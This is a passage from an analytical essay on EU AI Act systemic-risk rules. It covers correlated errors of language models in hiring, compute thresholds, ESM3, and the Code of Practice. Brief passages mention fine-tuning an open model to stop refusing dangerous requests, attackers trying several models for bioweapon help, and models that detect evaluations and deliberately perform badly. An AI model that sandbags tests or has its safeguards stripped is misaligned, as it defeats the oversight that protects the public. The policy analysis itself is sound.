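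If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, so a mistake in the ranking can spoil both hires. A separate ranking would let the second firm assess the candidates independently. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human. If the rival switched to a human, it would be more likely to overlook the best candidate and leave that person for the firm choosing second. Neither firm considers this benefit to the other, so both would adopt the algorithm if it were slightly more accurate.

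Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, study hiring with any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that when each firm acts in its own interest, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as in the best possible arrangement. They consider this reassuring, but the proof assumes that, for any two candidates, each ranking is more likely to put the better one first. If the advice is systematically biased, the loss can be larger, and in the worst case it has no limit. The guarantee may therefore fail under shared bias, which is one of the main reasons people worry about monoculture. It also covers only the value to employers, not who gets left out.

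### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Employers could avoid a monoculture by buying from different companies, but only if the companies' models make different errors. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and others studied whether algorithms built from shared components treat the same people alike, an effect they called outcome homogenisation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale.

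One study compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

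*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a still higher figure, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models rarely all failed at once.

Using random guessing as the baseline makes the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a well-designed one will mislead many people too, so some of the agreement comes from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. But the cause makes little difference to an applicant whom every model misjudges.

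These studies mostly compare models in pairs, which can also mislead. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. A small example shows why. Suppose models A, B and C each answer the same four questions:

| Question | Models that fail in case 1 | Models that fail in case 2 |
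|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model fails on half of the questions and each pair fails together on exactly one. But in case 1 all three fail on the first question, and in case 2 they never all fail on the same question. An auditor who tested every model and compared every pair would get the same results in both cases.

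Chen then gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations between models predicted about 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look exactly like a shared failure. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, all the models failed on the same 7.9% of tasks.

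### Evidence from hiring

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these rejections were presumably correct, because the applicants were poor fits for the job.

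*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines where in training this agreement comes from. The study tested ten open models from different companies before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The models chose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen by coin flip, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

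Most of the increase came about because post-training made the models better at recognising relevant skills and experience, which employers want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of the older group and 14.5% of the younger group. Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing models one at a time is not enough. Their models were fairly small and saw short profiles instead of full CVs, so the exact percentages may not apply to real hiring.

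The best real-world data come from older technology. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of more than 4 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and recommends some of them. Its software turned down about 42% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. As a rough comparison, independent decisions at the average rejection rate would have left about 3% and 0.02% without a recommendation.

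Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess at pymetrics. However, the researchers designed the fictitious CVs to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they cannot tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well.

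They also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. An applicant would still have to apply for about 25 positions to reduce the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

### The number of jobs stays the same

Raghavan, who helped start this line of research, now argues with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Even when firms share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one can be hired by the next, because the runner-up at the first firm can be the best candidate left. The ten-employer example obscures this because it assumes that employers hire everyone above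 a fixed standard, and so assumes that there are more jobs when the tools are diverse.

A second simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each firm could hire only one person, supports the critique. Applicants who found a job got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the strongest candidates got several offers and could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random.

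The critique is convincing about the number of people left without work after a single round of hiring. It matters less if the same model is used year after year and keeps rejecting the same people. It also depends on a fixed number of places, so it doesn't apply to medical diagnosis, where no other patient gains if ten hospitals' tools miss the same tumour.

Hedden and Raghavan think a stronger objection is that a single algorithm misses information that several different ones could provide. In theory, employers could combine many algorithms into a better one. But in the Colombian law results, a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, which suggests that this is hard with today's language models.

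### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues propose a framework that allows both meanings of "systemic". They consider the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can spread unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which such risks can arise.

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
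| Single model | Many products depend on one model | A leading model's bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation at once |
| Multiple models | Different models fail in the same way | Banks' trading models, trained on similar data, all sell at the same moment |
| Model and platform | A platform amplifies what a model produces | The chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people without their consent, and they spread on X |
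| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into its decisions | A predictive policing system keeps sending officers to the same districts |

The Act's rules for general-purpose models deal best with the first level, where there is one model and one provider. Its rules for high-risk systems cover parts of the fourth, such as some uses in policing. The Act doesn't obviously cover the second level, which is closest to the financial meaning of "systemic".

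The Digital Services Act (DSA) partly covers the third level. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health and children. Platforms must also examine how their own design, including the algorithms that recommend content, contributes to these risks. The DSA does not define systemic risk beyond this list.

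Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA covers platforms because of their size, so a platform with many users stays covered even if its technology is outdated. Its list of risks also starts from harm to society rather than the capabilities of the technology. They acknowledge that because the list is open-ended, its meaning may depend on political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

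But the DSA doesn't solve the problem of correlated failure either, because each platform assesses its own service. If the chatbots on five platforms all gave voters the same wrong election date, each would have to deal with its own chatbot, but none would have to find out whether the others had made the same mistake.

The two laws also have to be compatible, because many platforms now contain general-purpose models. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties if the platform manages its risks under the DSA, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the platform's assessment includes how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse.

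### The case for looking at one model

The Act's narrower focus has a practical advantage, because the Commission can impose duties on individual companies. But if ten laboratories independently train accurate models that happen to share errors, none of them has done anything wrong, and it is unclear what any of them should do about the shared errors. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, employers hired best when they used the latest models, even though these shared more errors than a random selection did. A rule that forced some employers to use a weaker model for variety would be hard to defend to the applicants whom that model misjudged.

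For deliberate misuse, variety can even be harmful. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of complying with a request for help with a biological weapon. If the models fail independently, a person who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting help from at least one. If all ten products run on the same model, the chance is 10%. An attacker needs only one model to comply, just as a job applicant needs only one employer to say yes. Good safeguards on nine models therefore give little protection if the tenth has none, so it makes sense to require every provider of a highly capable model to secure its own.

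The possible harm is also much greater. A pandemic or a model that nobody can shut down could do irreversible damage before anyone could respond. Unfair hiring is serious, but it leaves time to detect and correct the problem. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to start with the catastrophic risks. However, this is a better argument for the order of priorities than for the definition. A review by Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually.

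### How much of the financial meaning is in the Act?

Some of the Act's wording uses the financial meaning of "systemic". "Reach" and "value chain" describe shared exposure, and Recital 110's reference to chain reactions describes contagion.

The requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities considerably narrows the definition. An outage at a popular vendor would not qualify, nor would a flaw in a cheap, mid-range model used in most hiring tools. Chatbots' false statements, often called hallucinations, are also a difficult case, because a risk that declines as models improve is hard to describe as specific to the best ones. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4.

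Correlated errors may be an exception, since better models share a larger proportion of their errors. But better models also make fewer errors, so the number of people wrongly rejected by more than one model could rise or fall. Suppose two older models each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, and half of each model's errors are shared. Both models then reject the same 10% of applicants in error. If two newer models each wrongly reject 5% and share 80% of their errors, that overlap falls to 4% of applicants. A provider would need figures on its competitors' models to know which effect was stronger.

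### Who is responsible for the whole?

The HLEG's requirements assign almost no responsibility for the ecosystem of models and products as a whole, less than Article 55 does, because each developer or user has to consider only its own system.

The claim is too strong for Article 55. The duty to assess systemic risks extends to the use of a model, so a laboratory whose model is inside most hiring tools might have to consider what happens when all of those tools fail in the same way, provided the risk meets the definition of systemic risk. The laboratory is responsible for the systems built around its own model, but it has no duty to check whether its model makes the same errors as its competitors' models.

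Carey identifies a further gap in the Act, which recognises systemic risk in models even though the harm usually occurs in the systems built on them. A system outside the listed high-risk uses may get little scrutiny. The gap is smaller for hiring, which is on the list, but each provider of a hiring tool still assesses only its own product.

That leaves public authorities to compare the models. The AI Office is better placed to do this than any company because it supervises the providers of all the most capable models. But Article 55 does not require it to make the comparison, and AI has no direct equivalent of the European Systemic Risk Board. Cost does not prevent such comparisons, at least on benchmarks. Chen spent about $270 on the reported experiments, and Kim and colleagues used many answers that were already public.

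Hiring is harder to monitor, because someone has to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next. Bommasani and colleagues argue that American agencies are poorly equipped for this. Their employment data are aggregated and anonymised, and the people whom every employer rejects may not share a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as race, age or gender. Measuring each vendor's market share does not help much either, since models from different companies can reject the same people. The researchers suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get data from the hiring vendors, which often hold the results of one person's applications to many employers.

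## Should training compute or intended use trigger the duties?

The AI Act uses two different tests to decide who has extra duties. The software firm's hiring tool is high-risk because of what the firm sells it for. The laboratory's language model comes under the systemic-risk rules mainly because of how much computation its training took. Companies can apply either test before anyone has measured the actual risk, which makes both tests convenient but fallible.

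### Intended use: Article 6 and Annex III

Article 6 makes a system high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if Annex III lists its use. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and elections. Only certain uses within each area count. In education, these include deciding who gets a place and watching for cheating in exams, but not drawing up the timetable.

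The hiring tool is on the list, but the software firm might try to use Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A program that only deletes duplicate applications might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a tool that scores applicants from their CVs stays high-risk. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons and still register the system in the EU database. The firm can do all of this as paperwork because it knows the tool's intended use.

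In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ebers (2024) objects that the list in Annex III replaces an assessment of the concrete risk. A tool that merely improves the wording of documents can be covered because of the sector that uses it, and its provider then has to show that it is harmless. But a robot that chats with elderly people in care may fall outside the list even though it could affect their mental health. Ebers found no explanation in the Act or its accompanying documents of how lawmakers chose the listed areas.

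### The arithmetic of 10^25

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, roughly those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways of estimating this total.

One starts from the model. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. That gives a rule of thumb:

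compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two models that Meta released in 2024 show what this means in practice.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^25? | Yes, almost four times over | No, about a third below |

The same company trained both models on similar amounts of text, but only the larger one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full number would overstate their training compute.

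The other method is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at half that speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

Estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30%, so a laboratory that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations could have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

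The Commission also uses a lower threshold to judge whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its indicative criterion is that training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. However, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it does not meet the criterion.

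### What counts as training

The European Commission asks providers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions, because a provider could otherwise make its total look smaller by leaving some out.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
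| Training any existing models whose weights the provider merged into the new one | Training the larger "parent" model in distillation |
| | Training separate reward models |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

If a laboratory generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The count sensibly leaves out compute used for evaluations, because including it would give a laboratory near the threshold a reason to test less.

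The exception for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large one, matters more. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens adds 7.2 × 10^23. The student's total is about 1.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold, even if training the parent took 5 × 10^25 and the student gained much of the parent's capability.

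This may help outsiders more than the laboratory itself. The Commission treats whatever a provider develops from one large training run as the same model throughout its life, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it harder to tell where one model ends and another begins. A smaller model that a laboratory distils from its own flagship might therefore share the flagship's status, though the guidelines do not settle this.

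### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A laboratory has to estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly months before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, it has to keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed the threshold.

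The laboratory can argue in its notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is much less capable than the most advanced models. The laboratory bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the laboratory must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

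A provider cannot escape the duties by arguing that its model has good safeguards. The European Commission considers that a model with near-perfect safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider has to keep managing. Hacker and colleagues would exempt such a model. The Commission's rule seems better, because if safeguards were enough to release a provider from the duties, nothing in those duties would oblige it to maintain the safeguards.

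The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for the Commission to consider. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

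These procedures correct mistakes unevenly. A laboratory with a harmless model above the threshold has a strong incentive to point out the mistake, but a dangerous model below the threshold is caught only if the Commission or the panel notices it.

Legally, the duties apply to a model as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, however much compute was used to train it. According to the summary in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the Commission's online edition of the provision, either the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities can trigger notification. But under the guidelines, the only triggers for now are the compute threshold and a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A laboratory that trained a leading model with unusually little compute could therefore be subject to the duties without, on the Commission's reading, having to notify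 anyone.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own. According to the European Commission, a company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

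For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to retrain the whole model on more than 5 trillion tokens. If the software firm fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of CVs and job descriptions, it would use about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 50,000 times less than the threshold. The firm would still be the provider of its hiring tool, but not of the model inside it. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly for the future.

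If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a company that modified the Llama model with 5 × 10^24 operations would become a provider only if it did not know, and could not estimate, how much compute Meta had used to train the model.

The larger problem is that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Someone might fine-tune an open model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, using far less than a third of the compute used to train the original. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that person as a provider if it learned of the modification and found that the systemic risk had changed significantly.

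### Why count operations at all?

The strongest argument for using training compute as the trigger is that a laboratory decides how many chips to reserve before it trains a model, so it can estimate the compute before there is a model to evaluate. If the authorities know months in advance that a very large model is coming, they can ask about its security and testing while the laboratory can still change its plans.

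Compute is also a single number that experts can check against chip records and electricity use, even when they may disagree for weeks about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The test costs small companies almost nothing. A firm that trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens uses about 5 × 10^22 operations, and can see without any safety testing that it is far below the threshold.

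The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable approach at present. That is a reasonable defence of using compute as a first filter to pick out the models that need a closer look.

Without the provider's records, a model's training compute is open to dispute. When laboratories don't disclose the figure, the research group Epoch AI estimates it partly from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Llama 3 70B at 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, about three times the true figure, which wrongly placed the model above the threshold. The Commission can demand the records from a provider, but researchers and competitors cannot.

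### What the count misses

The same error is evidence against compute as a measure of ability. Llama 3 70B was below the threshold, but it did as well on the benchmarks as Epoch AI would have expected from a model with twice the threshold's compute. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was also below the threshold, at 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25.

Better training methods widen this gap. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would then take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2027. A fixed threshold would miss new models with that ability while still covering older, less efficient ones.

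The count also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and can do better when they have more time. Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores, because the extra computation at the time of answering breaks the usual relationship between scores and training compute. It thinks the smaller "mini" versions of these models were probably below 10^25.

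The threshold also doesn't depend on where a model is used. Hacker and colleagues point out that it may exclude a small model deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and include a huge one that society barely uses.

Most of these objections are to relying on compute alone. The text of Article 51 also covers models that match the most advanced ones on suitable benchmarks. But the Act leaves the Commission to specify those benchmarks, and the 2025 guidelines still describe this as future work. Until the benchmarks are specified, compute largely determines which models are covered.

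### A protein model that escapes both triggers

ESM3 is a protein-design model that scientists use to predict a protein's shape or to propose new proteins with a chosen function. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined whether ESM3 could also help someone make a biological weapon. They divided an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon.

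They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model has to be general-purpose before it can have systemic risk.
2. The Commission's criterion requires a model to generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins.
3. Its compute is below 10^25 in any case, so nothing would presume it to have high-impact capabilities.

ESM3 is not obviously high-risk either, since Annex III does not list protein design as a use.

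The case rests partly on a doubtful compute figure for ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train, about ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model. But they also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly one-fifteenth of the threshold. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's service.

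If so, the gap is wider than they argue. They suggest that the Commission could drop the language requirement, but the downloadable version would still fail the compute part of the criterion. They also suggest testing whether a model can do many different tasks within one field, such as biology, which would work better. The Commission could also call ESM3 general-purpose under its existing exception for unusually versatile models and then designate it. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as an example of an input or output type, which suggests that lawmakers had such models in mind. The Commission would still have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

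Qureshi and colleagues also consider amending the Act so that a model could have systemic risk without being general-purpose, and using other laws, such as export controls on technology with military uses. They prefer designation together with new guidelines, which would be quicker.

It is uncertain how dangerous ESM3 is. The ratings of the seven steps are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation, and an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection. Some of the cited researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the risk. However, the duties on systemic risk exist partly to make providers investigate such doubts, and ESM3's provider does not seem to be subject to those duties.

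### Counting users

A model can also matter because many people rely on it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises a 2025 report led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The report proposes that providers submit monthly figures on how many people use their models directly, whether in a chatbot or through other companies' software. The AI Office would add up these figures, and a model with millions of users could come under the systemic-risk rules even if it was not advanced. Providers with a few thousand users would not have to report.

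Requiring companies to report how many people use their models would address a weakness of the compute threshold. A mediocre model that millions of people consult every day could, through small biases in its answers, affect public opinion more than a brilliant model that few people can afford. Most companies already track their users, so the reports would not cost much.

The Act already takes a model's reach into account. Under Annex XIII, the number of end users is one criterion for designating a model as posing systemic risk, and a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption supports a designation but does not trigger the duties automatically, as training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations does.

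User numbers are known only after release, too late for precautions the provider should have taken beforehand. Counting only direct users also understates a model's reach in hiring. If 500 recruiters use a tool to rank two million applicants, the model has 500 users, but the people it can harm are the applicants. A measure of reach should include the people affected by a model's outputs, although they are much harder to count.

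If the Commission designated a widely used but unremarkable model, the provider could also object on legal grounds that it had no systemic risks to assess, since these must be specific to high-impact capabilities. According to the report for the Joint Research Centre, how far to extend the rules beyond the most advanced models is partly a political choice.

### Is a capability trigger compatible with risk-based law?

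Ebers makes a more basic objection. He argues that the duties for models with systemic risk do not belong in a risk-based law, which should regulate applications and not the technology itself. Because a general-purpose model has no particular application, nobody can set precise standards for when its risks are systemic. The Act elsewhere defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but defines systemic risk by its impact on the market or on society as a whole.

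He also gives three reasons to distrust the compute threshold. Risk depends on context, design and training quality as well as compute. Smaller models can be as risky as larger ones and even outperform them. And the figure was political, since France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

If the threshold of 10^25 operations was meant to exclude Mistral's models, it did not work for long. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations and training Mistral Large 2 took about twice the threshold.

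The obvious reply to Ebers is that nobody can assess a use before it exists. The laboratory decides whether to release its model before anyone has built the hiring tool. If the model's weights are free to download, the laboratory cannot recall them after a dangerous use appears. A law that applied only once there was a specific use would come too late to prevent the harms that are hardest to reverse.

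Systemic risk can be assessed in terms of probability and severity, like other risks. A laboratory can estimate how much its model raises the chance that an attacker succeeds and how many people a successful attack would harm, although these estimates will be much rougher than for a medical device. Ebers himself accepts that nobody can reliably assess the risks of a new technology in advance, and wants the law to require monitoring throughout its life. The duties for models with systemic risk require this monitoring.

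Ebers is right that 10^25 operations of training compute are not in themselves a danger, but the threshold only decides who has to assess the risk. Annex III similarly classes a hiring tool as high-risk before anyone has examined it, and Ebers criticises that too. His broader objection is to sorting products into categories in advance, whether by use or by compute. Assessing every product case by case would be more accurate but would take far more work from companies and authorities.

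Ebers wrote before the Code of Practice, so his complaint that providers had no guidance on systemic risks is partly out of date. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported his research, though he states that the work was independent and the views are his own.

### A threshold from 2023

Recital 111 of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, calls the training-compute figure of 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing.

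By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above the compute threshold and could not rule out another 22. They included video generators but no biology models. That count is now well out of date. Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

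The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a legal instrument for updating details of a law. In July 2025 it planned to brief national governments on an update, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. That October, the Joint Research Centre published six studies, one of them on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but by April it had not committed to a change, and its consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

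Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the number of models covered only briefly. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only two were above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, on a more speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. On that projection, the higher threshold would cover about as many models in early 2027 as the old one did in 2025.

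A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. Epoch AI expects only about 11 notable models a year by 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. But laboratories do not always know how much compute their rivals use, so they could not be sure in advance whether their models would qualify. Older models would also drop out as the largest runs grew, which would worsen the moving target problem.

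Capability benchmarks would be closer to what the Act is meant to identify, but they will take longer to introduce. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on a report about an internal Commission note, lists the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission "de-prioritised" for the year.

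## What must providers do about systemic risk under the Code of Practice?

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not explain how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns these duties into ten commitments, which form a procedure that providers repeat throughout a model's life. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code a minimum standard that goes far beyond previous industry practice.

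Cyber offence, one of the four risks every signatory must assess, shows how the procedure works. The Code defines it as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks by making them easier to carry out or more damaging. OpenAI, a signatory, sets out its version of the procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template for such documents with detailed sample rules, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

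### Writing the framework

The provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept, which protections it needs at each level of danger and who is responsible for them. The framework also includes a forecast of when the provider will build a model more dangerous than any it already has.

The laboratory must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. The laboratory then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something suggests the framework is inadequate.

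OpenAI calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and says its new framework applies the relevant parts of it to legal requirements in the EU and California. The new framework follows the Code's order closely, with sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks, and separate risk tiers for each of the four specified risks.

### Identifying risks and imagining how they happen

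Under Measure 2.1, the laboratory must include the four specified risks. It must also list other risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which of them are systemic. In doing so it considers, for example, how quickly the harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a few people could cause it. A laboratory can therefore conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to economic security, but it cannot leave out cyber offence, which is one of the four specified risks.

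The outcome depends on how the company defines "systemic". According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. These thresholds are easier to apply than the Act's "significant impact on the Union market", but narrower. If hackers used a model to steal the medical records of ten million people, the theft might cause no deaths or property damage. The Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights, so a company that applied the two thresholds strictly could miss a risk that the law covers.

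The laboratory then develops scenarios for each risk. One scenario might be that a criminal group uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software, write a program that exploits it and attack hundreds of hospitals on the same night. The Code lets the laboratory decide how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them.

### Testing the model and estimating the harm

To analyse cyber offence, the laboratory starts with information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of competing models. It then tests the model, for instance by giving it hacking tasks and comparing its results with those of human experts.

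A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. The testers must therefore get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, for example by giving it hacking tools, more computing time or extra training. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must reduce the risk that the model detects the test and deliberately performs badly. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. ALTAI set no such standards for its question about malicious use.

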